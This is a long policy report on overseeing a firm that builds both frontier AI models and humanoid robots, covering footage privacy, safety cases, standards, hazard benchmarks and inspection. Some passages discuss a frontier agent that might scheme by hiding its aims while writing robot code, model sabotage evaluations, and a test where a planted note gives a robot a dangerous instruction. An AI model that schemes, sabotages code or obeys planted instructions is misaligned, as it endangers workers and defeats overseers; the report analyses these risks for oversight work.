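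Filters also miss people. If visitors appear in 5% of the fleet's footage and the filter fails to blur them in 1% of that footage, 200 camera-hours a day would still show them. Friends could recognise many of the blurred visitors by their clothes or voice, or by the address. Filtering is therefore a useful extra protection for recordings that the firm already has good reason to keep.

A separate store for safety data would address the conflict better. Only investigators could open it, and the firm could use the data to correct dangerous behaviour but not to teach the robot new chores or improve the firm's advertising. Tesla's division between safety clips and training recordings is a start, though the notice alone does not prove that the company separates access to them. People would also disagree about which uses count as safety, since a recording of a dropped glass can teach a robot both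 to avoid injuries and to wash up faster.

The fourth proposal, a ban on reuse by the firm's other businesses, matters most for an integrated firm. Without it, the firm could use footage from kitchens to train its frontier model, which millions of strangers use. Perlo and colleagues note that text models can memorise and expose personal information, and that simple prompts have led commercial robots to disclose proprietary information. The GDPR already restricts new uses of personal data that people would not expect, and the EU's Digital Markets Act limits how designated platforms such as Google combine personal data across services. Neither Tesla nor SpaceX is designated, and American law has no general equivalent.

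A ban on training frontier models on recordings from homes would have a drawback if such training made the models better at spotting hazards for the robots. The firm could still use its frontier model to analyse recordings for the fleet, as long as it did not train the model on them. Enforcing the ban would require a register of the data used to train each model. The register would have to include synthetic data, because otherwise the firm could train a control model on the recordings and then train the frontier model on the control model's output.

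The separate safety store and the ban on reuse should come first, because they remove the least justified uses while keeping the recordings that prevent injuries. Ordinary footage would then need the customer's separate consent and a face filter. These steps still leave out guests, who may not have consented even if the customer has. Tau lets anyone present stop a visit, and regulators could extend that idea by requiring robots to pause storage and discard the last ten minutes when anyone in the room asks, without needing an account or a name. After an accident, however, the robot would have to keep the safety clip even if someone objected, because otherwise the person responsible could have it deleted.

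## Requiring and reviewing a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain has required one for each offshore oil platform since the early 1990s. A robotics firm can write one to show that its robots are safe enough to work. The clips it keeps after a collision can explain that accident, but they do not show that its other robots are safe enough to keep working. The overseer reads the safety case before the robots start work and decides whether it is convincing.

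Several laws already require parts of a safety case, mostly under other names. No authority yet requires an integrated firm to produce a single safety case covering both its frontier model and its robots.

### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose a robot hands parcels to workers in a packing bay, and the firm claims that its gripper will not injure their fingers. As evidence, engineers close the gripper on a force gauge 200 times and never measure more than 90 newtons. The argument is that these readings support the claim because an international specification for robots that work beside people limits steady pressure on the hand to 140 newtons, and the motor cannot squeeze harder than it did in the tests.

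A reviewer could accept every measurement and still reject the safety case. If software sets the motor's limit, an update could raise it, and the 200 readings would not be evidence about the updated robot. Engineers call a fact that would undermine a claim a "defeater". The 140-newton limit is for working adults, so the same evidence would not support using the robot in a nursery.

### Cases for the model, the robot and the fleet

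An integrated firm needs three cases because its robots can hurt people in three quite different ways:

| Case | Example of a claim | Main evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The frontier model will not slip faults into the robots' software | Tests of the model, records of code review | The reviewers rely on the same model |
| Robot | One robot will not seriously injure anyone in a warehouse | Force, braking and fall tests, hours of work | The robot moves to a site with untrained visitors |
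| Fleet | No single fault or break-in will injure many people before the firm can stop it | Staged releases, protection of update keys, timed stop drills | Every robot fails in the same way at once |

The fleet case is the easiest to overlook, because a firm may assume that 10,000 safe robots make a safe fleet. Suppose each robot has a control model that steers around people and a separate monitor that stops the robot if the control model fails. If each misses one person in 1,000, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same person about once in a million approaches. But Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, point out that many systems share the same visual encoder, the part of a model that interprets images, and that every system built on it inherits its weaknesses. If the control model and the monitor share an encoder that fails to recognise someone in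 reflective clothing, both could miss that person. The joint failure rate could then be close to one in 1,000, and a fleet that passes people a million times a day could have nearly 1,000 joint misses a day instead of one.

The cases also depend on one another. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp wants a frontier AI agent to write its product code, but the agent might scheme, that is, hide its real aims while pursuing them. To argue that its robots are safe, RobotCorp needs a safety case for the agent, but frontier developers do not currently give their customers safety cases.

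An integrated firm can get the safety case from its own AI staff, which is an advantage, but then no outside customer checks it. Barrett and colleagues identify attacks on the assurance process itself as a risk, which matters if the firm's frontier model helps to test its robots. Switching off a suspect AI agent does not remove code that it has already written for robots in service.

### What the model case can use

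Frontier developers' risk reports are a good start. In 2025 Google DeepMind argued that its models could not scheme effectively because they did badly on tests of stealth and situational awareness. RobotCorp's safety case uses the same argument, which will no longer hold once models pass the tests. Anthropic published a broader pilot report the same year on whether its models might sabotage its work. It judged the risk very low but not negligible, and METR, an outside evaluator, largely agreed. Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which commits them to explaining to the AI Office why the remaining risks of their most capable models are acceptable.

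These reports deal mainly with weapons, cyberattacks and sabotage through software. An integrated firm would also have to cover what its model could do with the robots, including through the code and simulations it produces for them.

When a robot maker uses another company's model, the developer may forbid the intended use. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), a model that plans a robot's tasks, forbids safety-critical uses where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. Read literally, this excludes most work near people. The robot maker would need other safeguards, such as force limits and separate collision sensors, that work even when the model is wrong. An integrated firm has no outside supplier to impose that condition, so the overseer should impose it.

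### Standards for the machine

The best template for a robot safety case comes from self-driving vehicles. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, calls for a safety case, an independent assessment, and indicators that the company tracks on the road to check whether its claims still hold. It does not define how safe a vehicle must be. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act sets a benchmark in general terms, since it aims for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but there is no equally natural benchmark for a robot that folds laundry. The act also makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information or withhold information it is required to disclose.

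Factory robots have a long-established two-part safety standard, ISO 10218. According to OEM Magazine's *ISO Publishes New Industrial Robot Safety Standards*, its 2025 edition is the first major revision since 2011 and adds requirements on cybersecurity, collaborative robots and functional safety (whether protective systems work when needed). ANSI, the American standards institute, notes that the part on robot systems grew from 72 to 223 pages. The United States has adopted both parts as a national standard.

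No existing standard fully covers a humanoid robot in a factory. BSI, the British standards body, explains that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, that the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that must balance to stay upright, and that ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply in industry. ISO 25785-1, which is meant to fill this gap, was still a committee draft in mid-2026. The draft applies only to workplaces closed to the public and does not cover freezers or loads such as molten metal. A new edition of ISO 13482, for robots in homes and shops, had reached its final draft by then, and ISO says it sets requirements for physical contact between robots and people.

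The EU's new Machinery Regulation will generally apply from 20 January 2027, as Liu notes. It requires the manufacturer to assess the risks and keep a technical file, which could supply much of the robot case. An outside body must also assess safety functions that rely on machine learning with "self-evolving" behaviour, though it is debatable whether that includes a control model that stays fixed between updates. Changes that the manufacturer planned from the start do not count as substantial modifications, so the original assessment has to cover them, but hardly any firm can assess next year's control model in advance.

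Until this summer, a manufacturer faced the prospect of complying with both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's high-risk rules. The act lists product laws in two sections, and its high-risk duties apply directly only to products under the laws in Section A. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment published on 24 July according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), moved the Machinery Regulation to Section B. This ends the double compliance, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* says that, in principle, a manufacturer will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Freshfields' survey, published before the change, describes the high-risk rules as covering AI in machinery. The act's duties for general-purpose models remain.

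China is writing standards specifically for humanoids. It released a national framework in February (Xinhua, *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI*, 2026). A draft guideline in August proposed at least 100 key standards by 2028, including rules for grading robots' abilities and giving them unique identifiers (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026). In December the industry ministry proposed nine mandatory standards and gave the public seven days to comment (MIIT, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示*, 2026).

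Two of the nine planned standards cover electrical and mechanical safety. According to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), the planned ethics standard is unusually specific. It would require each robot to have a code that nobody can alter, keep reminding people that it is a robot, and get the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact. Manufacturers cannot yet cite any of these standards as evidence because they are still only planned.

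| Document | Position in late 2026 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | In use for autonomous vehicles | A required level of safety |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Published | Risks from a robot moving around |
| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition published, new edition at final draft in mid-2026 | Industrial and medical robots |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in mid-2026 | Homes and public places |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | The frontier model behind the robot |
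| China's nine humanoid standards | Proposed in December | Detailed requirements, still to come |

Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity or standards. Because research has concentrated on single robots, a firm will find much more published support for a safety case for a single robot than for one covering its fleet.

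### Why the stop button can make things worse

Pressing the emergency stop on a factory arm cuts power to the motors, and brakes hold the arm still. A walking robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its joints, so cutting its power may make it fall on the person who pressed the button. Prather's talk *The Future of Humanoid Standards* ranks instability as the leading safety concern for humanoid robots.

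If a 60 kg humanoid falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, it releases about 470 joules (60 × 9.8 × 0.8), as much as a 24 kg sack dropped from two metres. The fall can take just over a second, which leaves someone kneeling beside the robot little time to move away.

A safer design keeps the power on while the robot crouches or sits, and then cuts it. But this relies on sensors, a charged battery and balance software, and a fault in any of these may be why somebody pressed the stop button. The reviewer should therefore ask for a balance controller separate from the main computer, backup power, and tests in which engineers disable each part while the robot is carrying a load. If a controlled crouch can still fail, people need to stay at least the robot's height away from it, which is possible in a warehouse but not in a narrow hallway at home. The reviewer can also ask whether the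 robot needs legs for the job, since a wide wheeled base avoids most of the problem.

Software that detects people is no substitute for these measures. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's planning model can bring a robot to a safe stop when someone gets too close. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that the feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and a safety rating would require evidence of how rarely the stop fails.

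### Testing a model's judgement of danger

A robot can move perfectly and still put a phone in a bowl of water. Researchers call the ability to recognise such dangers semantic safety. Google DeepMind built the best-known tests of it, ASIMOV, and introduced them in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025).

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version. The researchers used AI to turn injury reports from about 100 American hospitals into scenarios, and had five people judge each one. In one of the 319 written scenarios, a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model must name the likely injury, judge how serious it is, and decide whether telling the grandmother would help. In 287 short videos, the model must recognise the danger and find the last moment when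 a robot could have prevented the injury. Each of 164 images comes with a physical limit on the robot, such as a maximum load of 20 kg, and the model must point only to objects the robot can handle within that limit.

The best models of September 2025 named the likely injury in 92% of the written scenarios, on average. They were worse at judging what an action would do, where the top score was 74%. GPT-5's accuracy was 40 percentage points lower on video than on text. On the images, the best model broke the robot's limits in 38.6% of cases and the worst in 75%. Smaller models generally scored lower, which is a concern because robots need small, fast models on board. All the models improved when they had longer to think, but a robot doesn't have that time when it is about to step on someone's hand.

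Those models are now out of date. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's newer planning model beats its predecessor and other frontier models at following safety instructions and noticing people nearby. The company has also added a test, ASIMOV-Agentic, of whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions, recognizes impossible tasks, and asks a person for help when unsure. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, calls this test necessary but insufficient because it does not certify a whole robot or determine what that robot may do at a given site.

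*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026), an independent test, had models control robot arms in 92 simulated tasks and 13 real ones, all with a hazard. Some instructions were harmful in themselves. In other tasks, a laptop lay in the path of a drink, a cat jumped into the basket where the robot was about to put a dumbbell, or a written note contained a dangerous instruction for the robot. *LEASH* counted near misses as harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand.

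| Model | Harmful runs in simulation, out of 276 | Harmful runs on a real arm, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11% | 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18% | 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9% | 2 |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | 10 |

Grok's result deserves attention because Grok comes from SpaceX, Tesla's sister company, although nothing suggests that it controls Optimus's limbs. Grok's trouble was partly due to unsteady movement rather than poor judgement, and 13 runs is a very small sample.

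With an added layer of safety checks, four of the models caused no harm on the real arm, but a model that caused harm in 20% of such runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing 13 without harm. The simulation also poorly predicted how the models would behave around people. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra rarely refused to work near a person, but none of the models that did well on the real arm managed to move a cleaver around a hand or pass someone a knife. This caution prevented injuries, but it also shows that a firm cannot rely on simulated results without checking them on real machines.

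### What accident-free hours prove

In its robot case, a firm will probably want to cite all the hours its robots have worked without hurting anyone. If serious injuries happen at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln(20) ÷ n ≈ 3/n

To claim fewer than one serious injury per million hours, the firm needs 3 million hours without one. Ten thousand robots would reach that in 300 hours each, or under three weeks at 16 hours a day. One serious injury in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

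The sum counts every hour as separate evidence, which is wrong for robots that share software. A fault that appears only after 400 hours of continuous running would not show up in 3 million hours split evenly across 10,000 robots. The Boeing 787 had a similar fault, a counter in its generator control units that would overflow after 248 days of continuous power, and in 2015 the American aviation regulator ordered airlines to restart the aircraft's electrical system regularly. The units were meant to back one another up, but they ran the same software and could all have shut down together. Three weeks of work would also miss a fault that appears only in winter sunlight or on a wet floor.

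Easy settings weaken the claim further. Suppose the robots spent 95% of their hours in aisles with nobody nearby. Only the other 150,000 hours would then provide much evidence about the danger to people, and their upper bound would be 20 serious injuries per million hours, twenty times what the firm claimed. The average might still be accurate for that warehouse, but it would be badly wrong for a shop where people are always close.

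If the firm releases a new control model every two weeks, each version gets at most 2.24 million hours before it is replaced, so none reaches 3 million. The firm can argue that the old evidence still applies because little has changed. That may be fair if the update only corrects a battery reading, but retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the fault the firm meant to fix.

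Trying an update on 1% of the fleet first catches disastrous faults, but the firm needs laboratory tests and records of near misses to catch subtler ones. In a week, 100 robots would work 11,200 hours. If the new version caused 100 serious injuries per million hours, there would still be a one-in-three chance of seeing none that week.

Robot hours are least useful for the fleet case, which concerns how often an update causes a fault across the whole fleet at once. Estimating that rate requires counting updates. After 50 updates without a fleet-wide fault, the upper bound on the rate is about 6% per update. At 26 updates a year, that allows for one or two fleet-wide faults annually, however many hours the robots have worked.

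### How the Nimrod's safety case failed

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had probably touched a hot pipe in a bay with no fire detector or extinguisher. A recent safety case for the aircraft had rated the relevant hazard as improbable.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case had been the best chance to find the flaw. He blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had presented its work as finished when about 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% had no classification. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without checking it properly.

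A robot firm could easily repeat the mistake of treating a clean record as proof of safety. Unresolved hazards might now be harder to spot because a language model can write a plausible paragraph to close each one in an afternoon, as Barrett and colleagues warn. A good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but AI can now produce a coherent one that nobody at the firm understands.

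### A reviewer's checklist

1. Check that each claim names the robot, software version, task, place and people. "Safe for logistics" could mean almost anything.
2. Find the statement that would do most damage if it were false, and examine its evidence first.
3. Compare the tests with the planned use. Look for tests of an older version, on a cleaner floor or with lighter loads.
4. List what the safeguards share, including cameras, encoders, power and update keys. Reject any sum that multiplies their failure rates as if they shared nothing.
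5. Ask what the robot does if someone presses stop, the battery dies or the network fails while it is carrying something.
6. Ask which tests and which pages an AI model produced, and which person checked them.
7. Read the open hazards before the closed ones, and find out who accepted them.
8. Look for the events that would make the firm withdraw the case. If there are none, the firm has not said what would change its mind.

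Part of this needs a visit, because a document cannot show whether the robots on the floor match the ones in the case.

### Keeping the case from becoming paperwork

Critics object that a firm will always manage to write a safety case in its own favour. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who must show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, when they should look for ways it could cause harm. A detailed standard with a pass mark avoids some of this bias, and a small manufacturer may find it cheaper to follow. But there is no finished standard for a walking robot in a factory, and no robot standard covers a frontier model that writes the robot's code. For now, not requiring a safety case would realistically leave much less evidence about whether these systems are safe.

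Independent review is the usual remedy, but it can be neglected, as it was with the Nimrod aircraft, whose safety case had an independent adviser. An overseer can make neglect less likely by choosing the reviewer, charging the firm for the review, and giving the reviewer the raw test records instead of a summary. Few people understand both frontier models and walking robots, so the overseer may need a small team, and some of its members will probably have worked for the firm or a rival.

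Requiring counter-arguments would address Leveson's point more directly. The firm would pay a separate group to write the strongest case against release, and would have to answer each objection or list it as unresolved. Barrett and colleagues use a method called Assurance 2.0, which sets out a negative view beside the positive one. They would also require the decision-maker to show that they can explain the case, predict what the system will do, and challenge and revise the argument. A reviewer might ask the head of robotics what happens if a camera fails while the robot is carrying a box down a ramp, and then test the prediction. Barrett and colleagues have designed such tests but have not yet used them on real decision-makers, so nobody knows whether the tests can distinguish understanding from good preparation.

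The firm should also agree in advance when the case lapses. Suppose it claims at most one serious injury per million hours. If that were true, four or more in a million hours would happen only about 2% of the time, so four would be strong evidence against the claim. But waiting for four people to get hurt is hard to defend, so a better trigger would use a more frequent event, such as a robot failing to stop for someone approaching. The case should also lapse, without any statistical test, if the firm moves the robots to a new kind of site, loses control of an update key, or discovers that two safeguards share a part. The robots could then go back to the last version with a valid case, or work only where nobody can come near them. These triggers depend on the firm reporting such events after release.

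Triggers are probably the most valuable of these remedies, because they work even if the reviewer missed something. They also take little work, so firms with small fleets can use them. A firm with 500 robots in its own buildings could write a short case with a few clear triggers and leave the full counter-argument until it wants to send robots into homes.

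## Inspecting data centres, factories and places where robots work

A safety case describes machines, software and sites that its reviewer may never have seen, so an inspector has to check on site that the firm described them truthfully. An integrated firm trains its models in one place, builds its robots in another and may put them to work in a third. An inspector who knows only one of these sites can easily misjudge the others.

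One example is the integrated firm from the comparison of thresholds, which has trained a frontier model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and keeps 12,000 humanoid robots in its own factories.

### What each site can reveal

At the data centre, electricity is the easiest thing to check, because the utility company has its own meter. xAI has run part of its Memphis site on gas turbines, and for that part an inspector would need fuel records instead. Suppose a site draws 115 megawatts, about what Tesla reports for Cortex 2. If each chip takes 1.4 kilowatts with cooling and performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the site has about 82,000 chips and would need about 106 days to train the frontier model. A firm that reported the whole run there but drew full power for only a month would need to explain the discrepancy.

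An inspector can use the meter to estimate the most computation a site could have done, but not what it was for. Answering customers' questions also uses power, and some of the computation at SpaceX's sites is for Anthropic. The inspector therefore needs the scheduling records and the copies of the model that engineers save during training. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed testing such records by picking a random stretch of the training run, repeating it from one saved copy, and checking whether the result matches the next saved copy. At the rental price used earlier, repeating 1% of this run would cost about $5 million. The match would not be exact, because chips round numbers slightly differently.

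These methods suit frontier models, but they would probably miss the training run that matters most for the robots. Training the 7-billion-parameter control model takes 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which the same site could finish in 43 minutes, too short a time to notice in a monthly electricity bill. A Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would require a plan for Congress that includes proposals for automated and continuous monitoring of AI hardware. Continuous monitoring might record the run, but someone would still have to work out that it produced a new control model.

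An inspector can check how many robots a factory has built against the parts it received. If each humanoid has 30 joint motors and the factory received 390,000, the firm had enough for 13,000 robots. If it built only 12,000, it should be able to show where the other 30,000 motors went. Suppliers' invoices are good evidence because the firm cannot easily rewrite them. If Tesla and SpaceX made their own chips at Terafab, inspectors would not have an outside supplier's invoices for those chips. The inspector can also open a few robots to see whether they contain the declared chip, since a faster one could run a much larger model.

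The factory also sets whose updates each robot will accept. The firm signs each update with a secret key, and the robot checks the signature against a matching public key that the factory installed. An inspector can read the public keys on a finished robot. If the robot has two and the firm declared only one, somebody else can send it updates. The firm may keep the secret key at headquarters, preferably in a sealed device that works only when several people approve. The inspector compares the device's log with the list of releases there, and asks about any signature that matches no release.

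Where robots work, an inspector can compare their actual tasks with those in the safety case, measure their speed and grip, and read the injury log. Talking to workers privately is often more useful, because they can say which robots they avoid. Good results during a single visit prove little, though. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted, and American researchers found the excess emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads. An inspector should therefore compare measurements from the visit with the robots' recorded speeds and emergency stops from the month before.

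### Which agencies can enter today

American law lets inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enter a workplace at reasonable times and question workers in private. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses entry. The standard for this warrant is lower than in a criminal case. Inspectors can meet it with a specific sign of danger, such as a worker's complaint, or with a neutral plan that selects sites by a general rule. A plan to inspect every warehouse with more than 50 mobile robots would probably qualify.

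In *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a Brooklyn junkyard, the Supreme Court allowed warrantless inspections of "closely regulated" industries under three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest, the regulatory scheme must need warrantless inspections, and the statute must limit inspectors' discretion enough to substitute for a warrant. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court refused to treat hotels as closely regulated and noted that it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. Robotics has no comparable history of regulation, so a statute allowing warrantless inspections of robot factories would risk being struck down. It would also add little, because OSHA can already ask a judge for a warrant without telling the employer first.

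*Patel* is a bigger obstacle at the data centre, where most of the evidence is in records. The Los Angeles police demanded hotels' guest registers on the spot, and the Court held that a hotel must first have a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker. It accepted that officers who suspected tampering could guard the register in the meantime. An inspector could similarly protect training logs by taking a hash of each file, which is a short digital fingerprint. If the firm altered a file while arguing its case in court, the fingerprint would no longer match.

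Other agencies can enter sites for narrower reasons. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can inspect places that make or hold motor vehicles, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can inspect factories and warehouses for consumer products. At Tesla's Fremont plant, an NHTSA inspector could examine the cars but would have no authority over the Optimus robot line. The CPSC would have a clear reason to visit once Tesla made robots for sale to households.

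The EU's market surveillance regulation lets national authorities make unannounced visits, buy a robot under a false identity, take it apart, and demand access to its embedded software where they need it to judge compliance. The power to demand software access matters more since the Digital Omnibus, because the AI Act's high-risk rules, which have their own provisions on source code, no longer apply directly to machinery.

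For general-purpose models, the AI Act lets the Commission request documents and evaluate a model, either directly or through independent experts. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since August 2026, but they do not include a right to enter a data centre.

| Site | United States | European Union | What nobody can routinely check |
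|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | OSHA or a state agency, for hazards to staff | Labour inspectors; the Commission can test the model remotely | Training runs and who used the chips |
| Robot factory | OSHA or a state agency; NHTSA for vehicles; CPSC for consumer robots | Labour inspectors; market surveillance authorities | Custody of the signing keys |
| Warehouse or other workplace | OSHA or a state agency | Labour inspectors; market surveillance authorities | Whether a remote model is directing the robots |
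| Home | Nobody without consent or a warrant | Generally nobody without consent or a court's permission | What the robot does each day |

OSHA has no standard written for robots, but it can apply its rules on machine guards or employers' general duty to protect workers from "recognized" serious hazards. The industry already discusses the risk of a humanoid falling when someone presses stop, so an inspector might well succeed in arguing that this hazard is recognised. It would be harder to argue this about a control model that fails in an unfamiliar way.

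### Evaluators inside AI companies

Several proposals from 2026 would station outsiders at AI companies permanently instead of sending them on visits. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in September that companies host evaluators and give them access similar to that of employees. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation and reported that Anthropic had begun working with some. A White House body has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

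The SAFE AI Act would make this a legal duty and give the job to government evaluators, who would test a model before the company released it or used it internally. The bill would also create civil penalties for violations and emergency authority to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Targeted News Service reports that the sponsors released the draft text on 2 December. The bill would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, require limits on the inputs to frontier development. If those inputs included computing power, somebody would have to verify compliance at the data centre.

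The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills rely on independent verification organisations, as did an earlier House draft. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes that draft as requiring third-party audits of large developers. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that Californian legislators also want independent auditors stationed at companies building the most advanced models. Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026) reports that the state Senate passed a requirement for independent testing in July, but the House version lacks it and the session ends on 5 January.

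These proposals concern models, and most of them probably would not get an evaluator into a robot factory. At Tesla and SpaceX, the evaluators would sit with the staff who train Grok. Tesla has no frontier model, so it would not be a covered developer, and its robot line would stay outside the scheme unless the law treated companies under common control as one.

When one company builds both the frontier model and the robots, the duty to test before internal use gives evaluators a stronger case for access. A firm that lets its frontier model direct humanoid robots in its own factory is using the model internally, so evaluators could ask to see it tested with those robots. They would have a weaker claim to inspect the small control model, and probably none to inspect the torque settings or the injury log.

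The most detailed proposal has the same limits. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the American advocacy group ARI, would have a standing federal team examine each developer's safety practices, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. An incident report or a whistleblower could trigger an extra examination. The duties would apply wherever anyone used a covered model, including on a factory floor. But a model is covered only if its developer trained it with at least 10^26 FLOP, and the five risk areas are weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, manipulation and autonomy. Examiners could therefore check whether a model might take control of robots, but not whether the robots injure workers in ordinary use.

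*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) comes closest to covering factories. It would embed federal examiners at developers and give them full access to facilities and models, and it cites the Defense Department staff who work inside contractors' manufacturing plants. The examiners would look only at national security risks, which include a hijacked fleet of robots but few ordinary accidents.

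A small amendment could close most of this gap by giving the evaluators access to the model and the update system at every site under common control, including the place where the firm keeps its signing keys. Workplace inspectors would still handle injuries, but each group could call in the other.

### What older inspection regimes offer

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has posted resident inspectors at American power reactors since the late 1970s. The plant must give them a rent-free office and the same access as its regular employees, and it may not warn staff that an inspector is coming. Amodei's plan is similar but has no equivalent to the reactor's operating licence, which the commission can suspend. That threat gives the operator a strong reason to let inspectors in. Reactors also stay in one place and change slowly, whereas a resident inspector at a robot factory could not see the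 software that robots received after they left.

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a procedure called managed access to let inspectors search sites that contain legitimate secrets. During a challenge inspection, which one country can demand of another, the host may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers, log off computers, and limit inspectors to a certain number of rooms, which the inspectors choose. If the host refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern some other way. Managed access would work well at a data centre, where an inspector could confirm that a training run used the declared amount of computation without reading the code.

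The convention's timetable would be too slow for software, however. It gives the host up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country before it must let them inside the site's perimeter. Some chemical traces last longer than that, but a firm could replace the software on every robot in one night. Managed access for software therefore needs a freeze on the logs and signing keys from the moment the inspector gives notice. No country has ever requested a challenge inspection, so there is also little experience to learn from.

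The best precedent for counting robots is the 1987 INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each country could keep up to 30 inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, for up to 13 years. The Votkinsk plant still made a permitted missile whose first stage looked like that of a banned one, so inspectors measured vehicles leaving the plant and X-rayed missile canisters, without needing to see the production line.

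Counting robots at the factory gate would work well for a company that ships them to customers. It would work badly for Tesla, which keeps most of its robots and uses some in its own factories, so a robot could go from the production line to its first job without passing the gate. Humanoids also fit into ordinary crates, and a firm can ship them in parts. More fundamentally, a software update could turn a permitted robot into a banned one, which was not possible with missiles. Each superpower also treated the other's inspectors with some care because it had inspectors of its own abroad, an incentive that a company lacks.

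### How many robots to check

Suppose someone has altered 1% of a large fleet, for instance by removing the part that limits grip force. An inspector who picks one robot at random has a 99% chance of missing the problem. The chance of missing it n times in a row is 0.99^n, so for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered robot:

0.99^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298

The inspector therefore needs to check 299 robots. This number hardly changes with the size of the fleet, from about 295 for the integrated firm's 12,000 humanoids to about 300 for half a million household robots. Only small fleets need noticeably fewer checks, about 225 for a fleet of 500.

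The result holds only if the inspector, not the firm, chooses the 300 robots from a complete list of serial numbers. The check must also be reliable. If it misses an altered robot one time in five, the inspector needs to sample 373 robots.

Rare alterations are much harder to find. If one robot in 1,000 is altered, an inspector must check about 3,000 robots in a large fleet to have a 95% chance of finding an altered one. If only one robot in a fleet of 12,000 is altered, perhaps to hurt the person who works beside it, the inspector must check 11,400 to have the same chance. Sampling can therefore give some assurance about the fleet as a whole, but it gives very little to any one person.

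### Software that changes after the visit

If each check takes two hours, five inspectors need about three weeks to examine 299 robots. A firm that releases a new control model every two weeks would replace the software before they finished. Even if they finished in a day, an over-the-air update could alter every robot that night. Sampling is much better suited to hardware, because an over-the-air update can't add a missing part such as a force limiter.

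Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, argue that AI governance in general needs ongoing evaluation and cannot depend on occasional assessments. For a robot fleet, the most practical way to keep checking the software is remote attestation, a cryptographic check that shows which software a machine is running. It works roughly like this:

1. A security chip in the robot holds a secret key that is never supposed to leave it.
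2. When the robot starts, each piece of software takes a hash of the next piece before running it, and the chip records the hashes.
3. The overseer's computer sends the robot a random number.
4. The chip signs the number together with the recorded hashes and sends them back. Because the number is new each time, the robot cannot reuse an old answer.
5. The overseer's computer compares the hashes with those of the approved version.

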